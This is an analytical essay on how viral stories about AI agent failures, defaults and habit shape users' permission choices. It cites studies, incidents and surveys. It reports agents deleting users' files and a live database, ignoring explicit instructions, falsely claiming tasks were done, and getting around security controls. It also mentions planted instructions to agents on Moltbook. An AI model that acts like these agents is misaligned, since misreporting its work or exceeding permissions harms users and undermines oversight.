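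Reputation matters less for agent settings than for the public controversies Kuran and Sunstein had in mind. People can see what Carla posts, but usually not which permissions she has chosen. She could share an alarming story and leave full auto-approve on. A cascade might therefore change what people say about agents much more than what they do with them. Kuran and Sunstein also acknowledge that heavy publicity may fail to change behaviour. In the early 1980s the American media were full of warnings about AIDS and unprotected gay sex, but in the late 1980s a significant share of gay men were still taking the risk.

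### Two predicted errors

The first error these theories predict is that people will restrict dramatic risks too much. After a story about a deleted inbox, a user might remove the agent's access to email when a rule against deletion would have been enough. Kuran and Sunstein describe a finding by Kahneman and Tversky that helps explain such choices. People value a cut in risk from 1% to zero more than a cut from 2.1% to 1%, although the second is slightly larger. Uninstalling an agent eliminates the risk from it, while a sandbox or a narrower permission only reduces it. But Sunstein (2005) points out in *Precautions against What* that precautions create hazards of their own, and that availability affects which hazards people notice. A user who takes back her inbox may delete the wrong messages herself or miss a deadline the agent would have found.

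The second error is paying too little attention to dull risks. An agent might repeat a failed step all night and run up a bill for computing time, or report that it backed up a folder when it copied only half the files. A false report of success is especially unlikely to become a story, because the user doesn't know that anything went wrong, and if she finds out months later, she has no dramatic screenshot to post. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that one compelling scenario can also make it harder to think of others, so a user who keeps picturing a deleted inbox may never think to set a spending limit. In *Misfearing*, Sunstein (2006) uses the title word for both errors, fear without significant danger and neglect of serious risks.

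Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, make a similar argument about AI safety research. They use "trajectory neglect" for the tendency to focus on vivid catastrophes and identifiable incidents while underestimating harms that build up through repeated use. Such harms have no single moment that attracts attention, and they are hard to measure and trace to one cause. Their examples concern conversation, such as an assistant that keeps confirming a user's suspicions about other people, but an agent's small unnoticed errors could build up in a similar way. Li and colleagues argue for studying these harms and do not measure how common they are.

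Experts may be open to the same influence. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts named the risks that concerned them most and rated the severity of risks in their own fields. Overreliance and unsafe use ranked eighth of 24 risks as a top concern but twentieth for severity. The study suggests that risks outside an expert's own field may stand out for reasons other than severity, or that the experts cared about something the severity scale did not capture.

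### When restriction is not a mistake

The case against the distortion view centers on the possibility that people care about something the scale leaves out. Kahan (2005), in *Secret Ambition of Cass Sunstein*, calls Sunstein's account the "irrational weigher" model, in which people try to weigh costs against benefits but biases lead them astray. In *Cultural Evaluations of Risk* (2006), Kahan and Slovic reply that cultural values shape the risk judgments of experts as well as the public, and that a democracy should not simply dismiss popular fears as errors of reasoning. Slovic makes this argument even though people who think the public is irrational often cite his work on dread. Sunstein answers that the influence of culture is itself a product of limited rationality.

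Their dispute is about law, but it also matters for someone choosing an agent's permissions. A person who removes an agent's access to her email after reading Yue's post may judge the odds accurately and still object to any software that keeps acting after she tells it to stop, or dislike having it read her messages. Anyone who calls her choice excessive because the expected loss is 50 cents is assuming that she cares only about money.

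The criticism is much weaker when a user is wrong about the facts. A user's values cannot make a written instruction work like an enforced limit, and they do not protect the files of someone who wanted them safe but never thought about backups. Telling users how often the failure happens could help distinguish a mistaken estimate from a considered preference. A user who then restores the agent's access had probably overestimated the danger, while one who still refuses probably has another reason.

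## The view that habit and default settings matter more than stories

On a third view, users mostly don't act on the viral stories they read. People who think the stories teach caution and people who think they distort judgment both assume that users do. A user reads Yue's post, winces, and goes back to an agent whose settings she has not looked at since she installed it, or has loosened because the prompts were a nuisance. The maker's defaults, her own convenience and months without a problem all weaken the story's effect on her.

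### What defaults do

A default is the option that applies if a person does nothing. White (2021), in *The Limits of Defaults*, describes an organ donation experiment in which 82% of participants agreed to donate when donation was the default, and only 42% when it was not. A third group had no default and had to choose, and 79% agreed. Many people in the 42% group would therefore probably have agreed if they had been required to choose. Madrian and Shea (2001) found a similar gap in retirement saving. When joining the plan was the default, 86% of new employees joined, compared with 50% when it was not.

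Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, combined 58 studies with 73,675 participants. Defaults had an average effect of 0.63 to 0.68 standard deviations, according to a summary from Columbia Business School. If half would otherwise choose an option, an effect of that size would raise the share to about three quarters. The effect is also more than twice the average for the fear appeals that Tannenbaum and colleagues collected, although the two sets of studies measured different things. The results varied widely between studies, and White notes that recent research has found smaller and less consistent effects.

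People keep default settings because changing them takes effort, and perhaps also because they treat the default as the maker's advice. Both reasons apply to a newcomer with an agent, who may not know what a sandbox is and can reasonably assume that the developers do. But a retirement plan requires no further effort from its members once they have joined, whereas a default that requires approval for every command interrupts the user all day. Users may therefore be much more likely to change a cautious default for an agent than the defaults in these studies.

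### Worry without action

Research on privacy suggests that worried people often leave default settings unchanged, which makes the defaults matter more. The gap between people's stated concern about their data and their efforts to protect it has been called the privacy paradox since 2007. *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox* (Solove, 2021) reviews the main studies. In 2000, Spiekermann, Grossklags and Berendt had people shop online with a chatbot that asked them irrelevant personal questions. Most revealed enough in one session for the researchers to build a fairly detailed profile, and for many this contrasted sharply with what they had said about privacy. Acquisti and Grossklags found that, among people who were highly concerned about companies collecting details such as their name and address, 87.5% had signed up for a loyalty card with their real details.

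Beresford, Kübler and Preibusch ran an experiment in Germany with two otherwise identical DVD stores. One charged a euro less but asked for the buyer's date of birth and monthly income, while the other asked for a year of birth and a favourite colour. Nearly everyone chose the cheaper store, although 95% said they were interested in protecting their personal information. The lower price does not fully explain this. Cofone (2026) points out in *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* that when the prices were equal, buyers showed no preference for the store that asked for less personal information.

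Some commentators conclude that people don't value privacy much, despite what they say in surveys. Others blame biases and manipulative design for behaviour that people would not endorse on reflection. Solove thinks there is no paradox, because the attitudes are general and the behaviour is a decision about one risk in one situation. Someone can believe that agents are dangerous and still be willing to let one sort her receipts. Solove also argues that managing one's privacy takes so many decisions that resignation is rational. That argument fits permission prompts even better than privacy policies, since someone using an agent can face hundreds of prompts in a day.

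Cofone offers another explanation, that people give up data because they cannot tell what will happen to it. To test this, he offered 357 people a choice of Starbucks vouchers. A website would publish the name and favourite drink of anyone who chose the larger voucher. Participants could decide at once or wait a week for more information about the website, and the vouchers arrived on the same day either way. Cofone reasoned that people who fear giving in to temptation would pay to commit themselves early, while people unsure of the risk would pay to keep their options open.

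| Group | Chose privacy at once | Chose disclosure at once | Waited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting costs nothing | 25% | 53% | 22% |
| Waiting costs $1 | 20% | 65% | 14% |
| Deciding at once costs $1 | 10% | 29% | 61% |

Cofone concludes that uncertainty matters more than temptation, because a charge for deciding early changed many more people's decisions than a charge for waiting. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because only 22% waited when it was free, so a charge for waiting could not deter many people. Those who waited in the last group may also have just wanted the extra dollar. The first row is more striking, because nearly four in five people decided immediately when they could have waited for free and learned more about the risk. Cofone suggests that some of them wanted to get the choice over with, which is close to the habit view of permission settings.

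If uncertainty is the problem, a viral story can help by telling users about a danger they did not know existed, but another warning will not help much if users have given up because there are too many decisions. In either case, people's stated worries about agents are a poor guide to how they have set up their own, which is a reason to be careful with surveys about what people would let an agent do.

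### What users of one coding agent do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used records from Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Users with fewer than 50 sessions ran about 20% of them on full auto-approve, compared with over 40% among users who had reached 750 sessions. Claude Code asked about each action by default at the time, so these users had to turn the prompts off themselves. Convenience and experience seem to have influenced them more than the cautious default did.

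Some of the extra trust was probably deserved, since someone who has watched an agent succeed hundreds of times has some evidence of how reliable it is. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often. In the study, users with around ten sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9%. A turn starts when Claude begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

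These two trends are compatible because a user can correct an agent before it acts or while it is working. Suppose Claude is about to edit the wrong file. A new user sees a permission prompt and refuses. An experienced user gets no prompt, but notices what Claude is doing and stops it. Both catch the mistake, but only the second correction counts as an interruption.

Anthropic thinks the rise in interruptions is a sign of active monitoring. That may be right, but most of the common reasons for interrupting had little to do with danger. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause. In the largest group (32%), users supplied missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks. Because both figures are averages for users with similar experience, they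 don't show whether the people who turned off the prompts are the ones who interrupt.

Watching an agent and stopping it when it goes wrong also works better for software than for many other tasks. A developer can test code and undo a bad edit, but by the time a user notices a mistake in an email, the agent has already sent it.

### Ninety-seven per cent approval

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. Anthropic suspects that many people approve prompts by reflex. Its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for people paying less attention as they answer more prompts.

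Most of what a coding agent asks to do is harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI reviewer at OpenAI that assesses such requests one at a time and approves about 99% of them. A careful person might well approve 97%. Anthropic has stronger evidence of inattention from an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands planted among the approval prompts they saw.

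Users are much less compliant when Claude shows them a plan, and reject 39% of plans. Many of those rejections are probably about how to do the job rather than about safety. Still, they show that the same product can get people to read and object when it asks about something they understand and care about, which a single command in the middle of a task rarely is.

The habit also shows in people's standing rules. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed any command that starts with "python", which permits almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. Trębacz and colleagues found the same rule among a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI, who presumably know more about agents than most people. One configuration file always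 allowed a command that launches a second copy of the agent with its protections off.

Convenience can also outweigh protection in a single decision. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a user describes losing about 240 GB of files. Full access was on for an ordinary reason: the agent could not create files in its sandbox without running Python scripts. This is one person's unverified account.

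### The new defaults of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both decided that constant prompts were pushing users towards less protection, and turned to automated review. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate its effect with 10,000 actions by OpenAI's Codex. Of these, 9,280 stay within the sandbox, and the other 720 would each have produced a permission prompt under manual approval. The automated reviewer approves 713 and refuses seven. Codex finds a safer route for four of those seven, so the user has to answer three questions instead of 720. Cursor, which makes another coding agent, reports that its own version of automated review interrupts the user in only about 7% of chats.

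OpenAI released its version of automated review in April 2026, but it was off by default when Michael and Roesner tested Codex in May and June. Claude Code's default had been to ask before every file change and command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), which introduced automated review as an option in March, called that default "purposefully conservative". On 14 August, Anthropic went further than OpenAI and made automated review the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, as Hall's *PSA* (2026) reported the same day. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that most Claude apps on those plans would follow within a week, so the change now reaches people who do not write code.

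The effect of the August change depended on what a user had done before:

| User's earlier choice | What changed in Claude Code |
|---|---|
| Never set a default | A notice appears, and new sessions start with automated review |
| Set a different default | A one-time question about switching may appear |
| Pinned a default | Nothing |
| Wrote a very broad standing rule | The rule has no effect while automated review is on |

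A user who read Yue's post and decided to keep approving every action had no setting to change, because Claude Code already worked that way. In August, the software moved her to automated review unless she objected, just as it did for users who had never thought about permissions. She may be worse off as a result. The earlier Anthropic post calls the switch "arguably a regression" for people who review every action carefully, because the automated reviewer missed 17% of the 52 real cases of overreach in one test. But a user who had chosen to bypass the checks by default kept that setting unless she agreed to change it.

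If the third view is right about how powerful defaults are, most of the users Anthropic moved to a new setting will keep it. The company can check this by counting how many switch back.

### Stories that persuade the maker

A story that leads few users to change their settings may still affect users by persuading a company to change its product. In the clearest case, Matt Shumer, an AI investor, reported in July 2026 that an OpenAI Codex agent running GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted most of the files in his Mac's home directory during a clean-up, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* mentions two developers who complained publicly before OpenAI responded.

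On 16 July Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, wrote that OpenAI had investigated "a handful of reports" of deleted files (reproduced in Willison, 2026). Most often, the user had given the agent full access without a sandbox or automated review. The agent had tried to use a temporary folder as the home directory by changing the setting that tells programs where that directory is, but had deleted the real one by mistake. Sottiaux said OpenAI would add safeguards and start "guiding more users towards safer permission modes" (quoted in Slashdot, *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'*).

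OpenAI was responding to users' reports, and its response could affect people who had never heard of Shumer. But the company had released automated review three months earlier, and Trębacz and colleagues had justified it by citing problems with permission prompts. The reports seem to have given OpenAI a reason to steer people towards a protection it had already built. Sottiaux promised guidance, which is a smaller step than changing the default.

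The stop phrases that OpenClaw added after Yue's post are a probable second case. Anthropic's change of default looks different, because the company attributes it to habitual approval, supports it with tests and incidents from its own offices, and mentions no viral story. Public alarm may have had some influence, but there is no documented link. The change also runs against the obvious lesson of Yue's post, since she wanted her agent to ask before acting and Claude Code now asks for approval less often.

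### Who is missing from the usage data

Anthropic's figures cover only people who had already decided to use an agent. Most were doing software work, and many use it heavily. Anthropic has put average use of Claude Code at 20 hours a week. The February study's curves cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time the study was published five months later must have averaged about five a day. Someone who asks an agent to tidy her inbox once a month may never form that habit.

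People put off by a story don't appear in usage data, so a story that makes people more cautious can seem to make them less so. Suppose 100 people use an agent and 20 of them run it on full auto-approve. Then 50 of the other 80 read a frightening story and uninstall the agent. The share on full auto-approve rises from 20% to 40%, although nobody has loosened a setting and half the users have taken the strongest precaution. Losses that large are unlikely, and the February study appeared four days before Yue's post, so her story cannot explain its results. But people who disliked or distrusted Claude Code had presumably been leaving all along, which may explain some of the rise in auto-approval with experience.

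The frequency of a behaviour also does not show what changes it. If users approved 99% of prompts before a story and 97% after it, approval would still look like habit, but refusals would have tripled. To detect an effect, researchers need to compare similar users before and after a story, or people who saw it with people who did not, and Anthropic's figures include neither comparison.

The company also has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells the agent. It reports that people using automated review at its business customers complete about 25% more code changes. Its data shouldn't be dismissed, since it is far more detailed than anything outsiders could collect, but this interest is a reason to want the same measurements from someone else.

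The habit view is well supported for experienced developers, who approve most permission requests and often turn the prompts off, but much less so for newcomers, who have no habit yet and may never install the agent.

### Three questions that divide the views

The first disagreement is over whether the stories that spread are typical of what goes wrong. The view that stories distort judgment depends heavily on their being atypical. People who think stories teach caution can accept that the stories that spread are somewhat atypical, as long as the failures are real and could happen to the reader.

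The habit view depends the most on whether stories change people's choices. It predicts that regular users will change their settings little after a story, so it would be hard to defend if many of them tightened permissions and kept them that way. The other two views both require stories to have some effect, but they differ on whether that effect is good.

It is also unclear whether changing these choices protects anyone. An exaggerated post about lost photographs may mislead a reader about how likely such losses are but still prompt her to make a backup that later saves her files, while an accurate post may lead her to add a firmly worded instruction that the agent then loses.

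## Do the stories that spread match what goes wrong?

A viral story can mislead readers if the event did not happen as the post describes, or if it did happen but is unlike most of what goes wrong with agents. People wrote or staged many of the most alarming posts on Moltbook, the social network for AI agents. The stories of deleted files that spread later in 2026 are better supported, but they differ from the failures that experienced users report to researchers.

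### Who wrote the posts on Moltbook

Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026 as a forum where AI agents could post and people could only watch. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that more than 150,000 agents registered within three days. Screenshots seemed to show them discussing their consciousness, founding a religion called Crustafarianism, declaring humanity obsolete and inventing a secret language. Elon Musk called it the early stages of the singularity, the predicted point at which AI surpasses human intelligence. Kahn (2026), in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, quotes a science website that warned of a "total purge" of humanity.

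Several of these stories were discredited when someone looked for the source. According to Kahn, a researcher checked the three most viral screenshots of agents discussing private communication. Two led to people marketing AI messaging apps, and the third showed a post that did not exist. The Daily Dot described an X user who published screenshots showing how they had directed a bot to post its plan to "overthrow humanity". Peter Girnus said he spent 20 minutes writing a manifesto that Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, then shared in amazement. Complex reported his claim but did not confirm it.

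Posts were easy to fake because Moltbook had left its database open, which let anyone post as any agent. Wiz, the security firm that reported the flaw, wrote in *Hacking Moltbook* that about 17,000 people were behind the site's 1.5 million agents.

Li tried to measure human influence across the whole site from the timing of posts. OpenClaw agents wake at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, and decide whether to post. A person who tells an agent to post immediately breaks that rhythm. For each agent, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. An agent that posts almost exactly every four hours scores close to 0, while one that posts three times in ten minutes and then waits two days scores above 1. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which Li took as a sign of autonomy, and 54.8% scored above 1, which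 Li took as a sign of human influence. Li then traced six viral themes to their earliest posts, and none began with an agent from the autonomous group.

Li concludes that people drove the viral stories "overwhelmingly", but the timing of posts alone cannot establish that. An agent that posts at regular intervals may be following a script its owner wrote, and an irregular one may run on a laptop that its owner closes at night. Li's main check on the method was a 44-hour shutdown, but the paper contradicts itself about who came back first. It reports that irregular posters made up 87.7% of the accounts active in the first six hours after the shutdown, but also that the regular agents resumed before people returned. The traced screenshots are better evidence, although they cover only a few posts.

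Posts that agents did write reveal less about their intentions than the screenshots suggested. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes how owners use configuration files to set an agent's beliefs, manner and topics. Kahn adds that language models are trained on a lot of science fiction, so a request for a secret channel is a likely post on a forum for bots. There was also very little conversation on the site. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026), which covers the site's first three and a half days, reports that 93.5% of comments received no reply and more than a third of messages were exact duplicates. A long exchange between two plotting agents would have been unusual there, even if both were genuine.

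### How the correction travelled

Corrections to the Moltbook story appeared quickly. On 2 February, five days after the site opened and a day before Kahn's article appeared, Fortune (2026) quoted Gal Nagli of Wiz, who wrote that Moltbook was "largely humans operating fleets of bots". By 8 February, Business Today's *Moltbook hype unravels* (2026) had reported that an MIT Technology Review investigation found that people wrote the most dramatic posts. In March, Schneier's *On Moltbook* (2026) shared the investigation on his security blog, including its conclusion that even the bots' own posts were "more puppetry than autonomy".

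None of these reports shows how many people who saw the screenshots also saw the correction. The correction also became less accurate as it spread. Business Today quotes Gaurav Sen, a chief executive, telling his followers that MIT Technology Review had confirmed that "posts on Moltbook were fake". The investigation's finding was narrower, and Li stresses that tens of thousands of agents really were reading and answering one another's posts.

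An older story suggests that corrections can fail to catch up. In 2017, Facebook researchers let two chatbots negotiate, and the bots drifted into a shorthand that looked like gibberish. Newspapers reported that Facebook had shut them down after they invented their own language. The researchers had only adjusted the experiment, because they wanted bots that could negotiate with people. Dhruv Batra, who worked on the experiment, told Kahn that Moltbook's agents were echoing this coverage, which was probably in the text they had learned to write from.

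Moltbook had ordinary security problems that mattered more to owners. The open database exposed the access keys of 1.5 million agents and 35,000 email addresses. Kahn also cites an analysis that found hidden instructions to visiting agents in 2.6% of posts. Owners who heard about the exposed keys could replace them, while those frightened by a manifesto had no obvious setting to change. Some duller posts were also informative. *OpenClaw and Moltbook* (Binns, 2026) quotes an agent's report that it could now open any app on its user's phone and had tested this by scrolling through TikTok. If genuine, that post gave readers a much better idea of what they might be granting access to.

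### What caused the deletions

The deletion stories of 2026 describe losses that users say they suffered themselves, so the main uncertainty is the cause. The cause is clearest for Matt Shumer, the investor whose Mac lost most of its files in July. His post drew 4.5 million views, according to one report listed in the AI Incident Database. The agent was working in a high-autonomy mode, in which a second agent reviewed the work. The reviewing agent reportedly got the location of the home directory wrong and ran a command to delete everything in it, which Shumer stopped partway. He acknowledged giving the agent full access, according to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*. OpenAI's explanation of the reports it had investigated, which Willison reproduced, fits Shumer's account well, although it does not name him.

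Three days after Shumer's post, the developer Bruno Lemos reported that the same model had damaged a live database. eWeek describes a screenshot in which the agent wrote that it had "mistakenly ran destructive integration tests". OpenAI's explanation about home directories does not cover this case, so the stated cause comes from the agent's own account, which is weak evidence because agents often misreport what they have done.

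In September a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,000 working files. He had asked it to rebuild a test copy of his project without touching the originals. According to InternetUA's Ukrainian report *«Я щось зламав»* ("I broke something", 2026), the copy contained 614 Windows folders that pointed to the originals. During a clean-up, the agent followed these pointers and deleted about 55,000 files in under two minutes. Only about 7,300 of them should have been deleted. The agent had already finished ten similar tasks without trouble.

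That account is plausible because software that deletes folders has to treat pointers to folders differently from real folders. But it comes from one developer's Reddit post, which has since disappeared. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* had the word "allegedly" in a headline, but a later article on the same site, *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026), left the word out of its headline.

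Caution about such accounts is reasonable. In March, another user blamed Claude Code for repeatedly wiping out his unsaved changes, and the complaint reached the technology forum Hacker News. He later found that a tool he had built himself had caused the problem. By the time his retraction reached the discussion, people had been commenting for at least seven hours.

All four users were running agents on software projects or with wide access to a computer. Their stories are little evidence of what would go wrong with an agent that can only read a calendar. The causes established so far, such as a wrong folder name or a pointer mistaken for a copy, are more mundane than disobedience.

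### When readers ask for evidence

The late retraction on Hacker News resembles a pattern that Shi and DiFranzo looked for in 865 Reddit threads from January and early February 2026 (*When Visibility Outpaces Verification*, 2026). About half the threads came from r/moltbook, where people mostly speculated about agents, and the rest from r/openclaw, where they mostly discussed how to run one. Shi and DiFranzo searched the comments for signs that someone was requesting or offering evidence, such as "source", "proof", "I checked" or a web link. They then compared the highest-scoring quarter of threads in each community with the rest.

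| | Popular threads | Other threads |
|---|---|---|
| r/moltbook: threads with a request for evidence or an offer of it | 33.0% | 16.1% |
| r/moltbook: median wait for the first one | 4.21 hours | 0.34 hours |
| r/openclaw: threads with a request for evidence or an offer of it | 54.2% | 35.1% |
| r/openclaw: median wait for the first one | 0.00 hours | 0.00 hours |

People were about twice as likely to ask for evidence or offer it in popular r/moltbook threads as in other threads, but they typically took four hours to do so, compared with 20 minutes elsewhere. In two thirds of the popular threads, nobody ever did. Shi and DiFranzo suggest that readers treat a high score as a sign that somebody else has already checked. People can then come to believe early claims before any evidence arrives.

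How long threads stay active could explain both results more simply, even if nobody paid attention to the score. The r/moltbook threads averaged about two comments each. A quiet thread may be over within the hour, so any request for evidence in it has to come early. A popular thread keeps getting comments, which leaves more time for a request and makes a late one more likely. Shi and DiFranzo say they did not test for causes, and they did not measure whether the posts were true or what readers believed.

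A thread also needed only six points to count as "popular" in r/moltbook and three in r/openclaw, whereas Yue's post reached millions. The search terms were also too broad, because they matched any web link. In r/openclaw, half of the threads with a match had one within about 18 seconds of the post, which looks more like an automatic comment than a sceptical reader's.

Shi and DiFranzo propose three changes for platforms. When a post about what agents can do gets enough attention, the site could ask its author to add a link or label the claim as speculation. A badge could show whether readers had requested evidence or someone had supplied it. Unanswered requests could appear near the top of the thread, where latecomers would see them first. For a deletion story, the most useful evidence would be the record of commands the agent ran. Shumer's screenshot showed the command, but many users would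 not know where to find that record.

### More posts about agents

In their collection of Reddit posts, Rowe and colleagues found that posts about problems with agents' privacy and security increased steeply in early 2026. They link the rise to the spread of agents such as OpenClaw. Many of the posts describe users struggling to tell what an agent has done. One user said an agent had repeatedly described a system as "fully set up" when part of it had never been built.

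More posts do not necessarily mean agents were failing more often. If three times as many people use agents and post three times as many complaints, the risk to each of them has not changed. Rowe and colleagues counted posts, not users or tasks. They also included posts about fears that had not come true, as long as the writer was clearly distressed.

People also post quickly in response to events. When OpenAI retired a popular chatbot model in February 2026, posts from people grieving for an AI companion jumped within days. A viral story about an agent could cause a similar jump without any new failures. Even in a collection of harms, routine irritation was more common than disaster. Rowe and colleagues classified 45% of the posts as user frustration, often alongside another harm.

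### What users remember and what has happened to them

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) provide the best comparison between stories and experience in *Babysitting AI Agents*, because they examined Reddit posts and also questioned users. They started with 163,487 posts from January 2025 to June 2026 in eight Reddit communities, many of them about coding. They looked for cases in which an agent carried out a task in a way its user did not expect. These cases include overreach, but also false reports, flattery and wasted time. They exclude tasks that were simply too hard for the agent.

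A language model found such failures in 4,367 posts, or about 3%. It was usually right when it flagged one, but missed about a third of the failures that human readers identified in a test sample. Mittal and colleagues sorted the results into 23 kinds of failure.

In July and August 2026, 73 people who often used agents took a survey. Each person first described a failure from memory, then read about five of the 23 kinds of failure, with an example of each, and said whether each kind had ever happened to them. Between 14 and 17 people answered for each kind.

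| Kind of failure | Share of failures on Reddit | Users who had experienced it |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the user despite the evidence | 1.4% | 15 of 17 |
| Flatters or apologises too much | 1.3% | 13 of 16 |
| Sounds more certain than it should | 3.6% | 13 of 17 |
| Keeps running without making progress | 15.4% | 11 of 17 |
| Gets around a security control | 1.3% | 5 of 17 |
| Appears to succeed but misses the point of the task | 1.9% | 4 of 17 |
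| Exposes private information | 2.5% | 1 of 14 |

Across all 23 kinds of failure, the ranking on Reddit was almost unrelated to the ranking by experience. The correlation was 0.03, where 1 means that two rankings match and 0 means that they are unrelated. The ranking by what people recalled was also almost unrelated to experience, with a correlation of −0.06. Nobody mentioned flattery when asked to recall a failure, although 13 of the 16 people who later read about it said it had happened to them. This fits the availability heuristic, since an agent that apologises too much is easy to forget.

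The small numbers make some of these results uncertain. One case of exposed information in 14 answers is compatible with a true share anywhere from under 1% to about a third of similar users, so it may not be rarer than getting around a security control. The gap between exposed information and excessive agreement is too large to be chance. The correlations are less certain, because with only 23 kinds of failure to rank, a real correlation of 0.3 or 0.4 could easily come out near zero. The result for memory is weaker still, because only 36 people described a specific failure and their answers covered just 14 of the 23 kinds.

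The survey also asked only whether a failure had ever happened, so someone whose agent gets stuck every day counts the same as someone whose agent got stuck once. People post on Reddit only when a failure annoys them enough to write about it. Some mismatch between the survey and the posts is therefore unsurprising, and neither measures how likely something is to go wrong in the next task.

These figures also don't describe newcomers. Two thirds of the participants were aged 25 to 34, and most worked in software engineering (45%) or research (32%). Someone using an agent for the first time to sort her email might run into different problems, or fail to recognise the same ones.

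Mittal and colleagues classified failures by what the agent did wrong, not by what the user lost, so they have no figure for deleted files. Yue's story, the most famous one, would probably count as ignoring an explicit instruction, the second most common kind of failure on Reddit, at 13.0%. That makes the failure a common complaint, even if losing so much email was unusual. Such complaints may be becoming less common, though. Failures to follow instructions or plans fell from 31% to 21% of those reported over the 18 months, while complaints about agents that waste time and money or stop too early grew.

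### Serious failures that are hard to see

Rare failures still deserve attention if they do great damage. Participants rated getting around security controls and exposing private information as the most serious kinds of failure, both above 4 out of 5. They also expected more serious failures to be harder to notice, with a correlation of −0.61 between seriousness and ease of noticing. If they are right, the low figures for these failures may partly reflect underreporting, because people can only report what they have noticed. For example, a user may not notice that an agent has sent a customer list to the wrong service.

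However, these ratings are opinions, and only about half came from people who had experienced the failure they were rating. Those people found failures less serious and easier to notice than did people who had only imagined them. Failures that few participants had experienced may therefore have seemed more serious and harder to notice than they are. To find out, researchers would have to plant failures in real tasks and see which ones users catch.

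Some serious failures become public only because a company reports them. In 2026, for example, AI companies disclosed that their agents had entered outside organisations' systems during tests.

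## What surveys say people will let agents do

Most people have never used an AI agent. Usage data from software developers leaves them out, so surveys are the main evidence of what they would let an agent do. People are generally more comfortable letting AI find or suggest something than letting it send a message or spend money, but the size of the difference depends heavily on how the question is worded.

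### Who uses agents

Few Americans were thinking about agents when Yue's story broke. In *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), Pew Research Center asked 5,119 US adults to name the first type of AI they thought of. Of these, 29% named chatbots, 8% named robots or science fiction, and less than 0.5% named agents. Pew ran the survey from 17 to 23 February and Yue posted on the 22nd, so most people probably answered before then.

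Estimates of how many people use agents depend on what counts as an agent. *US consumers embrace AI agents but fear money risk* (Bacudo, 2026) describes a survey that SEON, a fraud-prevention company, published in November, in which 68% of 2,026 US adults said they use an agent at least once a week for a personal task. That figure is hard to believe if "agent" means software that takes actions. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that 72% of 5,154 US adults surveyed in July and August 2026 had ever used a major AI tool, so nearly all of those users would have to be running agents every week. In YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), a poll of 1,082 US adult citizens in April, only 39% used AI tools of any kind weekly, so many of SEON's respondents were probably thinking of chatbots.

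EY's *As AI moves from advice to authority, who defines its limits?* (2026) gives a more believable figure. EY, a consultancy that advises companies on AI, surveyed more than 18,000 people in 23 markets. In the previous six months, 16% had used AI that acted for them without human intervention. One in ten had bought something through an agent. Even these figures may be too high, because EY's examples include self-driving taxis and shopping carts that refill automatically, neither of which necessarily involves an AI agent in the sense used here.

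### From advice to payment

In YouGov's April poll, 60% of Americans had used AI to look up an answer, 24% to draft or proofread something, and 20% to write an email to someone. More than half (52%) would not consider using it to write an email. Among people who write with AI, 14% (about 6% of all adults) had sent whole AI-written documents or messages without editing them, though most presumably still sent them themselves.

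In June 2026, YouGov asked 1,126 US adult citizens about handing tasks to AI without any human oversight, including answering calls and messages. Most of the surveys about spending come from companies with a commercial interest in the results. Chain Store Age's *Accenture* reports on a January 2026 survey of 25,590 people in 16 countries by the consultancy Accenture. Chain Store Age's *Visa* covers a survey of US consumers by the card company, which would gain if agents made more payments. Ipsos' *Shopping with AI* (2026), which offers advice to retailers, draws on a March survey of 7,954 people in 15 markets, all of whom had heard of AI tools. In 2025, YouGov also asked Americans about shopping.

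| What the AI would do | Share | What people said | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare prices | 65% | They trust it to | YouGov, US, 2025 |
| Compare prices | 58% | They are comfortable with it | Visa, in Chain Store Age |
| Complete a purchase | 38% | They are comfortable with it | Visa, in Chain Store Age |
| Choose what to buy, within set limits, before the user pays | 32% | They are willing | Accenture, in Chain Store Age |
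| Answer calls and messages without oversight | 28% | They definitely or probably would allow it | YouGov, US, June 2026 |
| Spend money without limits | 27% | They are comfortable with it | Visa, in Chain Store Age |
| Place orders | 14% | They trust it to | YouGov, US, 2025 |
| Shop and pay alone | 9% | They would allow it | Accenture, in Chain Store Age |
| Make purchases autonomously | 9% | They would currently allow it | Ipsos |

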